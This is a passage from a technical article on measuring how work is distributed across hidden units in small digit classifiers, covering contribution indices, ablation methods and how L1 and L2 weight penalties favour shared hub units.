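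Dixit and colleagues divide the entropy by ln N, where N is the number of units, to make the index independent of network size. This fixes the maximum at 1 for every network, but values below the maximum still depend on N. If K units contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the entropy is ln K and the index is ln K / ln N.

| Units in the network | Units that work | Index | exp(entropy) |
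|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.35 | 5 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.30 | 5 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.87 | 100 |

Adding 190 idle units to a network with 5 working units out of 10 lowers the index from 0.70 to 0.30. If half the units work in both networks, the index rises from 0.70 at 10 units to 0.87 at 200. An index of 0.70 can correspond to 5 working units out of 10, 25 out of 100 or about 41 out of 200. The index can fairly compare networks of the same width trained with different penalties, but a fall in the index from narrow to wide networks does not by itself show that fewer units are working.

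Ecologists call this formula Pielou's evenness. *Bioinformatics Strategy for 16s and 23s rRNA Metabarcoding Data* defines it as the entropy of species' shares in a community divided by the logarithm of the number of species. *Does Evenness Even Exist?* found a weak but clear correlation (0.18) between this measure and the number of species, and attributes it to samples that miss some of the species. The number of units in a neural network is known exactly, so that cause is absent, and the dependence in the table comes from the formula itself.

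This dependence is a flaw for some questions but not for others. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, list six properties that a measure of sparsity should have. One is that adding zeros to a list should make it count as sparser. By that standard, the index should fall when idle units are added to the network, as it does. Another is that duplicating the whole list should change nothing. The index lacks this property, since 5 working units out of 10 score 0.70 and 10 out of 20 score 0.77. Of the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard compared, only the Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, has all six properties. With K equal working units, it equals 1 − K/N, the share of units that are idle. The Gini index is therefore a good choice for finding what fraction of a network is idle, but a poor one for finding how many units are working.

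### The effective number of units

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), gives that number directly. It is calculated in the same way as breadth, but over units instead of classes and with squared contributions. Ecologists call it an effective number of species. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains that a community with an effective number of u is as diverse as one with u equally common species. Similarly, a layer with an effective number of 5 is as concentrated as one in which five units contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) used the exponential of entropy to estimate how many dimensions a layer's output effectively has.

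Raising N to the power of a published index value gives exp(H), the effective number of units. An index of 0.5 means about 3 effective units in a layer of 10 and about 14 in a layer of 200.

Adding completely idle units does not change the effective number, but it is sensitive to many small contributions. Suppose five units contribute 0.2 each, and sampling noise gives another 195 nearly idle units estimates of 0.012 or −0.012. The effective number is then 11.4 instead of 5, and the index is 0.46 instead of 0.30. A related measure, the participation ratio 1/Σpᵢ², is 6.5. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that the participation ratio never exceeds exp(H), and that both equal K when K units contribute equally. A large gap between them therefore suggests a long tail of small contributions, which sampling more orderings might reduce.

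Even an accurate effective number does not show whether a network has hubs, because it measures concentration rather than how classes share units. The effective number of units per class is calculated from one row of the map, while the overall number is calculated from each unit's strength.

| Network | Effective units per class | Effective units overall | Breadth of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
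| Ten specialists, one per class | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Two units that share every class | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Ten units that share every class | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ten specialists show the greatest concentration within each class, yet none of them is a hub. Overall concentration separates the specialists from the two hubs but not from the ten generalists. One therefore needs to know both how many units the network relies on and how broadly each contributes.

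*Who Does What?*, an early paper on contribution matrices by Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, makes a similar distinction. It defines one index for how far a task is localised in a few neurons and another for how far a neuron specialises in a few tasks. The localisation index is the standard deviation of the neurons' contributions to a task, divided by its largest possible value. With five working units that contribute equally, the index is 0.33 in a network of 10 units and 0.44 in networks of 100 and 200, so it depends much less on width once the network is large.

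### A unit that suppresses the default digit

A unit can pass both tests and still do something much narrower than its column suggests. Suppose the output biases favour the digit 1 by 2 points, so the network answers "1" when every hidden unit is off. Nine special​ist units each fire on a different one of the other digits and add 1 point to that digit's score. A tenth unit, the suppressor, has an activation of 1 on every image except the 1s, where it is off, and subtracts 3 points from the score for 1 when active.

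On an image of a 7, the score for 7 is 1 and the score for 1 is 2 − 3 = −1, so the network answers correctly. Without the suppressor, the score for 1 rises to 2 and the answer is wrong. Without the specialist, all the digits except 1 tie at zero, which counts as wrong here. The network needs both units, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 for the digit 7. The same holds for the eight digits other than 1 and 7. On images of a 1, the network is right whichever units are on, so no unit gets any credit.

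The suppressor's column therefore has nine entries of 1/2 and one of zero. With half of the total strength and a breadth of 9, it easily qualifies as a hub. Yet it affects the score of only one digit and only distinguishes 1s from everything else.

This unit does contribute, because the network fails on nine digits without it, but it would be wrong to conclude that the unit detects something useful for recognising each of them. The self-connection that held back "no action" in Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network is a comparable case.

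The errors after an ablation help identify such a unit. Without the suppressor, the network misreads all nine other digits as 1. Removing a unit that detects a stroke shared by several digits would probably cause more varied errors.

### A unit that never changes

If we replace the suppressor with a unit that has an activation of 2 on every image and an outgoing weight of −1 to the digit 1, the new unit cancels the head start exactly. If we also add a tenth specialist, which fires on 1s and adds 1 point to the score for that digit, the network again classifies every image correctly.

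Setting the constant unit to zero restores the head start and makes the network fail on the other nine digits, while mean ablation has no effect. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that replacing a unit's output with a constant is equivalent to removing the unit and adjusting the next layer's biases. Here, changing one output bias could replace the unit entirely.

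Working through the orderings gives the following Shapley values for the two units.

| Unit | Ablation to zero | Ablation to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor (silent on 1s) | 1/2 for nine digits, 0 for "1" | 0 for nine digits, 1 for "1" |
| Constant unit | 1/2 for nine digits, −1/2 for "1" | 0 for all ten digits |

Mean ablation also gives a more accurate picture of the suppressor, which looked like a hub but is a specialist for the digit 1. When all digits are equally common, its mean activation is 0.9, so replacing its activation with the mean subtracts 2.7 points from the score for 1 on every image. That is enough to keep the other nine digits from being mistaken for 1s, but the network now gets the 1s wrong.

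Constant activations of this kind exist in large language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a handful of activations that were thousands of times larger than the median and stayed nearly the same whatever the input. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero reduced average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94. These are single values at particular positions in the text, not hidden units in a digit classifier, but they show how much the results of zeroing an activation and replacing it with its mean can differ.

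The difference is often small, however. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of units that language models use for grammar. In five models whose mean activations were close to zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the means were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

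The digit networks may be more like GPT-2 in this respect. Every ReLU unit that fires has a mean activation above zero, so a vertical strip in the zero-ablation maps of Dixit and colleagues could come from a constant unit or a suppressor. A second map with mean ablation would help identify both.

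## The digit-classifier experiments on regularisation and hubs

Dixit and colleagues trained digit classifiers with one hidden layer of between 5 and 200 units. They used an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty, and ran ten trials of each. All the networks classified more than 90 per cent of the images correctly. This is a low threshold for MNIST, and the networks may not have performed equally well. A network with 91 per cent accuracy makes more than four times as many errors as one with 98 per cent.

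### Removing the most and least important units

In the networks with 200 hidden units, Dixit and colleagues ranked the units by contribution and then removed either the top 40 or the bottom 160.

| Training | Accuracy without the top 40 | Accuracy without the bottom 160 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | About 50% | Slightly lower than before |
| L2 | Around chance | Unchanged |
| L1 | Around chance, more markedly than with L2 | Unchanged |

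Chance is about 10 per cent, which is also what a network gets by giving the same answer every time.

The right-hand column shows the accuracy of the top 40 units alone, and the left-hand column shows the accuracy of the other 160 alone. With or without a penalty, the top 40 units are enough for nearly all of the network's accuracy. The other 160 still classify half the images correctly in the unpenalised network, but they do no better than guessing in the penalised networks. This suggests that the unpenalised network has a lot of spare capacity outside its core of 40 units, while the penalised networks have practically none.

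This test does not show whether the top 40 are hubs. Forty specialists, four for each digit, would give the same result, because removing them would ruin the classification of every digit and keeping them would preserve it. Only a map by class can separate hubs from specialists. Because Dixit and colleagues set activations to zero, a few constant units or suppressors among the 40 could also cause much of the collapse.

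### The map for 100 units

In the map for networks with 100 hidden units, the L1 penalty produced a few vertical strips and left the rest almost empty. Without a penalty, the contributions were spread evenly over the units.

Every row except the default digit's adds up to nearly 1, so in a perfectly even map of 100 units each entry would be about 0.01. If five hubs accounted equally for the whole sum, their entries would each be about 0.2, twenty times as large.

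Some entries are negative, because a unit can help with some digits and hurt others. Suppose a unit fires on a closed loop at the top of the image and adds to the score for 9. It helps with most 9s, but a 4 whose upper strokes nearly touch may also activate it, causing the network to classify the 4 as a 9. Training will keep the unit as long as it reduces the error on the 9s by more than it increases the error on the 4s.

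Dixit and colleagues also measured how much the units for different digits overlap in networks with 50 hidden units. They found overlap between 4 and 9, and between 3 and 8. Shared strokes are a natural explanation, since both pairs look alike, but hubs also produce overlap, even between digits that look nothing alike. If each digit relied on 10 of the 50 units, chosen at random, two digits would share 2 units on average. If the same five hubs were among the 10 for every digit, any two digits would share at least 5. The overlap between 4 and 9 is therefore evidence of shared strokes only if it is larger than the overlap between, say, 4 and 0.

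Dixit and colleagues did not look for the strokes or shapes that activate the hubs, so it remains open whether the strips belong to polysemantic units.

### Weight size as a guide to importance

If the important units had the largest weights, one could find the hubs without thousands of ablations. Dixit and colleagues compared the size of each unit's weights with its contribution. The correlation was high under L1 regularisation, but without a penalty it was close to zero in networks with about 50 hidden units.

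The ReLU function helps explain the difference. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large, but its effect on every class score and its column in the contribution map stay the same. In the digit task, a unit has 784 incoming weights and only 10 outgoing ones, so the total size of its weights may grow almost tenfold. The network's error is the same with either version of the unit, so only a penalty makes training favour the smaller one.

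Without a penalty, the starting weights also leave a lasting trace. Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, restate a known conservation law for networks that learn in infinitely small steps. For each hidden unit, the quantity

c = Σ (incoming weights)² − Σ (outgoing weights)²

stays constant throughout training, with the bias counted as an incoming weight. A unit that starts with unusually large incoming weights therefore keeps the same excess, whether or not it turns out to be useful.

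The law holds only when the training loss has no penalty. Adding an L2 penalty gives dc/dt = −2λc, so c shrinks toward zero. With the learning rate of 0.1 and λ of 0.001 used earlier, c falls to about 14 per cent of its starting value after 10,000 steps.

Pixels that are always blank add to the problem. Without a penalty, their weights stay at their random starting values, so they count towards the size of a unit's weights without affecting its output. A penalty shrinks them, so most of the weights that remain do affect the output.

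A newer study casts doubt on size as a guide to a weight's importance. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. Despite the title, they tested single weights, not whole units. They zeroed one weight at a time, ranked the weights by the resulting loss of accuracy and compared this with a ranking by size. The top 10 per cent of the two rankings overlapped by about 25 per cent at most, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

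The test may partly explain the low overlap. In a large network, zeroing one weight often changes no answers, so many weights probably tie and their order in the ranking means little. Zeroing one weight at a time also misses weights that can replace each other, just as ablating one unit at a time misses duplicate units.

Chen and colleagues got a different result when they changed many weights together. Some ways of disturbing the largest 10 per cent of weights lowered accuracy by 45 to 80 per cent, while disturbing the same number of random weights lowered it by 3 to 7 per cent. When they removed the largest 10 per cent and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10 to 20 per cent below its original level. Almost all of this lasting loss came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1 per cent, and the network recovered almost fully when they removed other parts of the top 10 per cent.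 Large weights therefore matter as a group, but most of them are individually replaceable.

### The missing penalty strengths

Dixit and colleagues do not report the strength of either penalty for the digit networks or name the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes. The missing penalty strengths are a serious gap in the comparison between L1 and L2, because a stronger penalty of either kind should leave fewer working units.

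Using the same λ for L1 and L2 would not make the comparison fair, because L1 would then shrink every weight smaller than 1 more strongly than L2 does, and a weight of 0.05 20 times as strongly. If Dixit and colleagues used similar values of λ, the greater concentration under L1 could simply result from a stronger penalty. Training networks over a range of penalty strengths and comparing L1 and L2 networks with the same accuracy would test this.

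The effect of each penalty also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If only the penalty acts on a weight, as with weights from blank pixels or units that never fire, each step is roughly the learning rate under either penalty. Adding an L2 term to the loss therefore removes such weights about as fast as L1 does, almost regardless of λ. If the digit networks used Adam in this way, the difference between L1 and L2 must come mainly from weights that do affect the error.

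The closest published example is *MSA on PyTorch Network trained on MNIST*, a tutorial for the msapy software that computes these contributions. It shows how to map each hidden unit's contribution to each digit, but it cannot reproduce the effect of a penalty because it trains without one. The tutorial trains a network with 32 hidden units for two passes through the data, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, and the network reaches 95.8 per cent accuracy on the first 1,024 test images. It then computes the contributions using 1,000 orderings and the same images, about 100 per digit.

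### What dropout, L1 and L2 did to modules

Two earlier studies compared weight penalties in small image classifiers, but they looked for modules instead of hubs. A module is a group of units more closely related to one another than to the rest of the network.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 units. Kording later co-wrote the paper on hubs. They trained nine networks at each of nine L2 strengths from 0.00001 to 0.1, seven L1 strengths from 0.00001 to 0.01 and fourteen dropout rates from 5 to 70 per cent. The L1 and dropout networks also had a mild L2 penalty. Lange and colleagues discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80 per cent, all trained with extremely strong regularisation.

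They measured how similar every pair of units in a layer was and searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score,

Q = Σ (e − a²), summed over the groups.

Here e is the share of all pairwise similarity that lies inside the group, and a is the share that involves the group's units, with each pair's similarity split equally between its two units. Subtracting a² removes the share expected inside the group by chance. The researchers wrote down four predictions before training the networks.

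| Subject | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Lower modularity | Much higher modularity, the largest effect of the three |
| L2 | Almost no effect | Higher modularity |
| L1 | Higher modularity | A surprisingly weak effect |
| Eight measures of similarity | General agreement | Measures based on inputs and on outputs found different groups |

Lange and colleagues found that dropout made the units within a group behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that a copy could take over when dropout switched a unit off. They had expected it to spread each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed. Near-copies share credit for the same function, which fits Ghorbani and Zou's finding that dropout moved units' contributions closer to zero. Dropout can therefore make a network both more modular and less dependent on any single unit.

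A hub can lower the modularity score, so the weak effect of L1 need not conflict with the vertical strips in the hub maps. Suppose that, in the layer just before the output, three units feed only class 1 and three feed only class 2, all with outgoing weights of 1. One of the eight similarity measures takes the dot product of two units' outgoing weights, so units that feed the same class have a similarity of 1 and units that feed different classes have a similarity of 0. The best grouping puts the three units for each class together and has Q = 0.5.

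If we add a hub with a weight of 1 to both classes, its similarity to all six other units is 1, so it links the two groups and the best score falls to 0.22. The network still has its specialists, but they no longer form separate modules. L1 could therefore create hubs without raising modularity, and the two sets of results are compatible.

Lange and colleagues also tested a range of regularisation strengths, which the hub experiments did not. They suggest that L1 and L2 had similar effects because both left a similar proportion of weights close to zero. The gap between L1 and L2 in the hub experiments might likewise shrink if the two penalties produced equally sparse weights. Lange and colleagues did not measure contributions by class, so their results cannot confirm this or rule it out.

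The input-based and output-based groups disagreed because units that responded to the same images did not necessarily affect the output in the same way. A hub's effect on the output is therefore a poor guide to what activates it.

### Why heavily shared units are hard to cluster

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules using only the networks' weights. They treated each network as a graph in which every unit is a node and the size of each weight is the strength of a link. An algorithm divided the nodes into 12 clusters. For each cluster, they calculated the proportion of its nodes' total link strength that leads out of the cluster, then added up the 12 proportions. The result, called the n-cut, is low when the clusters are well separated.

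A few very large weights can be enough to produce a low n-cut, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the real network with the shuffled versions. Their main networks had four hidden layers of 256 units. They measured every network twice, before and after further training that pruned 90 per cent of the weights. The figures for MNIST are averages over five runs.

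| Training | Real n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Runs lower than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| No regularisation, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L2, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

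None of these networks is very modular. Dividing the first n-cut by 12 shows that, on average, about 84 per cent of a cluster's link strength leads outside it. Without a penalty, the real networks were still slightly easier to divide than their shuffled versions. Under L1 they were harder to divide, and after pruning the difference was very large.

Filan and colleagues call the effects of L1 and L2 "irregular". In small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, for example, L2 lowered the n-cut from 10.69 to 8.05 before pruning, but after pruning the L2 networks had a higher n-cut than the unregularised ones. When L2 training produced an n-cut near zero, they retrained the network, because the algorithm had merely split off small groups almost disconnected from the rest. They used a strength of 0.00005 for both penalties, so L1 probably pushed most weights towards zero much more strongly than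 L2 did.

Hubs could explain why shuffling makes the L1 networks so much easier to divide. Suppose a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs has three incoming and three outgoing weights of 1, and all its other weights are zero. If all six large weights belong to the same hidden unit, the graph is a star with that unit at its centre. Any division into three clusters has to cut some of its links, and the lowest possible n-cut is 2.2. Shuffling can instead give each hidden unit one incoming and one outgoing weight. The graph becomes three separate chains, and the n-cut is zero. Breaking up the hub has turned a graph with no modules into three perfect modules, without changing the values of the weights.

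Like the star, the real L1 networks are harder to divide than networks with the same weights in random positions. Blank pixels could have a similar effect, since L1 removes their weights and leaves the large weights concentrated on the central pixels. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because Filan and colleagues left out the input layer when they analysed the small convolutional networks, and the L1 networks still had an n-cut of 10.31, compared with 5.30 after shuffling.

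The n-cut alone cannot identify hubs. In VGG, a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, shuffling lowered the n-cut from 8.19 to 3.82 even without a penalty. The concentrated weights may also belong to units in the middle of a deep network that have little effect on most classes.

### Newer evidence that L1 removes whole units

There appears to be no published replication of the hub maps as of December 2026. The closest newer experiment is by Nurisso and colleagues, who studied how units drop out of a network during training. Their conservation law implies that an unpenalised unit almost never loses all its weights. If c starts at 0.5, for instance, the incoming and outgoing weights cannot all reach zero, because c would then be zero too. (The outgoing weights alone still can, which would make the unit idle.)

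Nurisso and colleagues designed a penalty to remove entire units and compared it with ordinary L1. Although L1 acts on each weight separately, it removed about as many units as their penalty did, and more than expected if connections were lost at random. It also removed connections from the surviving units.

The comparison with random loss matters because each hidden unit in a digit classifier has only ten outgoing weights. If training set 90 per cent of these weights to zero at random, about 35 per cent of the units (0.9¹⁰) would lose all ten and become idle. A large number of idle units therefore does not by itself show that L1 concentrates work in particular units.

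Random loss would not produce hubs, though. The surviving units would keep an average of 1.5 outgoing weights, and fewer than one unit in 5,000 would keep six or more. Most surviving units would therefore contribute to only one or two digits. The strips in the L1 map instead show a few units contributing to most digits. Nurisso and colleagues did not measure contributions by class, so their experiment supports the finding that L1 leaves many units idle but does not test whether the remaining units contribute to many classes.

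The evidence for that breadth comes from a single easy dataset and networks with one hidden layer, where every hidden unit feeds the class scores directly. In a deeper network, a unit in an early layer could contribute to every class just because many later units depend on it, so its strip in the map would not mean that the classes share its outgoing weights.

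## Why weight penalties make outputs share a few units

L1 and L2 penalties both favour sharing hidden units between outputs, though neither has a term for sharing, because every hidden unit has incoming as well as outgoing weights. If ten outputs need the same feature, ten separate units need ten sets of incoming weights, while one shared unit needs only one. How much this reduces the penalty depends on how training divides a unit's strength between its incoming and outgoing weights.

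### Rescaling and neural balance

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number s, and dividing its outgoing weights by s, changes the penalty but not the outputs. Let ‖w‖₂ be the norm of the incoming weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares, and let ‖v‖₂ be the norm of the outgoing ones. After rescaling, the unit adds

(λ/2)(s²‖w‖₂² + ‖v‖₂²/s²)

to the training objective. The two terms have the same product for every s, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Both norms are then √(‖w‖₂‖v‖₂), and the penalty is

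λ‖w‖₂‖v‖₂.

For example, a unit with an incoming norm of 4 and an outgoing norm of 1 has a penalty of 8.5λ. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones makes both norms 2 and lowers the penalty to 4λ without changing any output.

In Shenouda and colleagues' version of the neural balance theorem, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms in any network that minimises the error plus an L2 penalty. If the norms differed, rescaling the unit would lower the penalty, so the network would not be at a minimum. *PathProx* (2022) contains an earlier version of the theorem. The theorem holds for any architecture, provided the unit's activation function is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. ReLU has this property.

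An L2 penalty steadily shrinks the difference between a unit's squared incoming and squared outgoing weights, so training can balance the unit without reaching the minimum.

### From squared weights to the multi-task lasso

Since only the product of the two norms matters, we can scale every unit so that its incoming norm is 1 and its outgoing weights carry all of its strength. The total L2 penalty then becomes

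λ Σₖ ‖vₖ‖₂,

summed over the units. Statisticians call this the multi-task lasso. The ordinary lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The multi-task version predicts several quantities from the same inputs and penalises the norm of each input's whole list of coefficients. In a digit classifier, the hidden units play the part of the inputs, and each list holds a unit's ten outgoing weights.

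The norms in this sum are not squared, so the penalty has a sharp point where all ten of a unit's outgoing weights are zero. A unit at that point stays there unless the gradient of the error with respect to those weights has a norm greater than λ. A penalty on squared weights can therefore remove whole units, even though L2 on a single coefficient never moves its minimum exactly to zero. With one output, ‖v‖₂ is |v|, so L2 on both layers has the same effect as L1 on the outgoing weights with the incoming norms fixed. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) proves this case and credits the argument to earlier work.

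The norm encourages sharing because it is smooth away from zero. Suppose a unit has an incoming norm of 1 and a single outgoing weight of 1, to the class "4". Adding a weight of 0.1 to the class "9" raises the unit's outgoing norm from 1 to √1.01, an increase of about 0.005. A new unit that supplied the same 0.1 to "9" would add 0.1 to the penalty, about twenty times as much.

*The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) uses the same approximation, √(c² + x²) ≈ c + x²/2c, where x is a unit's weight to one output and c is the norm of its weights to the other outputs. The paper proves that when a network has many outputs, in random order, the penalty on any one output's weights is approximately a sum of squares over the units that are already active. A squared penalty shrinks weights without removing them, so each active unit will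 tend to feed every output it helps to fit.

### What sharing saves under L2

Suppose D outputs use the same feature at strength 1. If each output has its own unit, every unit has an incoming and an outgoing norm of 1, and the total penalty is Dλ. A single shared unit has D outgoing weights of 1, so its outgoing norm is √D and its penalty is √D λ. For ten outputs, sharing reduces the penalty from 10λ to 3.16λ.

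After balancing, the single shared unit that replaces the ten smaller units has an incoming norm of 1.78 and ten outgoing weights of 0.56.

Real units rarely detect exactly the same feature, but Theorem 9 of Shenouda and colleagues covers units that are merely similar. Suppose all incoming weight vectors are scaled to norm 1, and two units with slightly different incoming weights feed entirely separate sets of outputs. If their incoming weight vectors are less than some distance δ apart, deleting one unit and giving its outgoing weights to the other lowers the training objective.

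The proof compares a saving with a loss. Merging the units reduces the penalty by

ε = λ(‖v₁‖₂ + ‖v₂‖₂ − ‖v₁ + v₂‖₂).

The penalty reduction ε is always positive when the two units feed separate sets of outputs. For example, outgoing weights of (3, 0) and (0, 4) have norms that add up to 7 before the merger, and the combined norm is 5 afterwards, so ε = 2λ. The error may rise because some outputs now receive a slightly different feature, but this rise shrinks to zero as the units' incoming weights approach each other. For sufficiently similar units, it is therefore smaller than ε.

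That last step works only if the loss changes continuously with the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy do. Shenouda and colleagues state the theorem for a wider class of losses, including one that requires an exact fit to every data point. The proof fails for that loss because even a tiny change in an output could break the exact fit.

The distance δ also depends on λ and the data. When the penalty is weaker, merging two units reduces it by less, so the units have to be more alike for merging to be worthwhile. The theorem compares two finished networks and does not show that gradient descent will lead from one to the other.

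### The same calculation for L1

There appears to be no published version of this calculation for an L1 penalty on a network with several outputs, so what follows is a derivation. Let ‖w‖₁ and ‖v‖₁ be the sums of the absolute values of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. After rescaling by s, the L1 penalty on the unit is

λ(s‖w‖₁ + ‖v‖₁/s),

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. The penalty is then

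2λ√(‖w‖₁‖v‖₁).

Similar balance conditions appear in published work. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) proves one for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, under penalties that sum any fixed power of the absolute weights. *From Local to Global Order* (Baldi and Rahmansetayesh, 2024) defines balance for any penalty that sums a separate term for each weight.

The important difference from L2 is the square root, but it does not change the factor by which sharing reduces the penalty for the ten outputs. If each unit has ‖w‖₁ = 1, the penalty is 20λ for ten separate units and 2√10 λ, or about 6.32λ, for one shared unit. This is a reduction by a factor of √10, the same as under L2.

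Splitting a unit into m identical copies, each with the original incoming weights and 1/m of the original outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Under L2 the total penalty also stays the same, because each copy's penalty is 1/m of the original unit's. Under L1 each copy's penalty is 1/√m of the original unit's, so the m copies together have √m times the penalty of the single unit.

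The table shows the penalty, in multiples of λ, when ten outputs need the same feature and that feature depends on one pixel with a weight of 1.

| Penalty | Ten separate units | One shared unit | Shared unit split into four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 on both layers | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| L1 on both layers | 20 | 6.32 | 12.65 |
| L1 on outgoing weights only, incoming norms fixed | 10 | 10 | 10 |

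The L2 penalty is thus lower when each unit serves many outputs, but it does not depend on how many copies of a unit there are. An L1 penalty on both layers is also lower when outputs share units, but it rises with the number of copies, so it should leave fewer working units.

In principle, a hub that forms under L1 may also serve fewer classes than one that forms under L2. If the earlier unit, with an outgoing weight of 1 to "4", gains a weight of 0.1 to "9", the L1 penalty rises by 0.098λ, while a new unit would add 0.63λ. Sharing still adds much less than a new unit, but the increase is roughly proportional to the new weight, instead of to its square as under L2. L1 can therefore hold an outgoing weight at zero when the class would benefit only slightly, which L2 does not do.

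### How L1 training removes copies

A lower penalty for a single unit does not guarantee that training will remove the copies, but gradient descent does remove them in a simple case. The network in this case has one input, one output and two copies of a unit. The incoming and outgoing weights are both 0.8 for the larger copy and both 0.6 for the smaller. The copies' strengths are therefore 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to the required output strength of 1.

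The error gradient increases a unit's incoming weight in proportion to its outgoing weight, and vice versa. L2 shrinks each weight in proportion to its own size. Both effects scale with the size of the unit, so they can cancel in two copies of a unit at once, even if the copies differ in size, and both copies remain.

L1 pulls each of the four weights down with the same force, λ. To keep the total strength at 1, the error has to push each of the larger copy's weights up with a force of 1.12λ and each of the smaller copy's with 0.84λ. The larger copy therefore grows and the smaller one shrinks, widening the gap further until nearly all the strength is in one unit.

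The same mechanism can do harm early in training. When a unit's weights are small, they receive only a small gradient from the error, but L1 shrinks them as fast as it shrinks large weights. They may therefore reach zero before the unit has learned anything useful.

### Evidence that L2 tolerates spare units

Shenouda and colleagues took a VGG-19 network already trained on CIFAR-10 with an L2 penalty. Its last hidden layer had 512 ReLU units, which fed the ten classes. The researchers kept the units' incoming weights fixed and solved the multi-task lasso for new outgoing weights that would reproduce the layer's outputs. Only 99 of the 512 units kept nonzero outgoing weights. Test accuracy went from 93.91 to 93.90 per cent, and the sum of the network's squared weights from 3,823 to 3,817.

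The number 99 is close to the limit their theory predicts. They prove that a layer of this kind never needs more units than the dimension of its activations times the dimension of its outputs. Both dimensions were about 10 here, so the limit was about 100.

The tiny change in the squared weights fits the calculation above. If the wide and narrow versions have almost the same L2 penalty, the penalty doesn't push training toward the narrow one. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 512 units were already idle, and Shenouda and colleagues did not measure what the 99 contributed to each class.

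In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the same method cut the last hidden layer from 4,096 units to 555 and reduced the sum of squared weights from 1,142 to 961, while accuracy stayed at about 72 per cent. Training had evidently not reached the minimum of its objective, so some of the spare units were there because training was incomplete, not because the L2 penalty would be the same without them.

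### A published relative of the L1 result

The closest published relative of the square-root cost is in the work of Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*. For a network with one input and one output, they study the penalty

Σₖ |wₖvₖ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1.

After balancing, this is the L2 penalty at p = 1 and, up to a constant factor, the L1 penalty on both layers at p = 1/2. The connection with L1 comes from the derivation, not from Nakhleh and Nowak.

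They prove that when p is below 1, every network that fits N data points with the lowest possible penalty has at most N − 2 active units. When p = 1, a lowest-penalty network can have arbitrarily many. The difference comes from the inequality (a + b)ᵖ < aᵖ + bᵖ, which generalises the calculation for copies. It holds for positive a and b when p is below 1 and becomes an equality at p = 1. Their networks also contain a straight-line term from input to output, and the penalty covers neither this term nor the biases.

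For networks with many inputs, they prove that at most N units are active when p is below 1. This result does not carry over directly to L1, because their penalty raises each incoming weight to a power separately, whereas the L1 cost takes the square root of the sum. It also covers only a single output, so it does not show whether several outputs share units.

### When L1 covers only the outgoing weights

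The bottom row of the table shows no benefit from sharing. If the incoming norms are fixed and L1 acts only on the outgoing weights, the total penalty is the sum of the absolute weights on all connections to the outputs. Ten weights of 1 add the same penalty whether they come from ten units or one.

Some earlier theoretical work on networks with several outputs measured a network's size by adding up a separate norm for each output. Shenouda and colleagues also point out that such measures do not correspond to L2 training.

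Without a limit on the incoming weights, an L1 penalty on the outgoing layer would have even less influence on the final network. Multiplying all the incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing the outgoing ones by 1,000 would make the penalty a thousand times smaller without changing the outputs. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on which layers it covers, which the term "L1 regularisation" does not specify.

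### Merging unrelated features

In the cases so far, sharing a unit lowers the penalty because several outputs need the same feature. A short derivation shows that combining unrelated features in one unit does not lower the penalty when those features serve different outputs.

Suppose class 1 depends on pixel 1 and class 2 on pixel 2, each with a strength of 1. With a separate unit for each class, the L2 penalty is λ + λ = 2λ. A merged unit has two incoming and two outgoing weights of 1, so its incoming and outgoing weight vectors each have norm √2, and the penalty is again 2λ. Under L1, the penalty is 2λ for each separate unit and 2λ√(2 × 2) = 4λ for the merged unit, so the totals are also equal.

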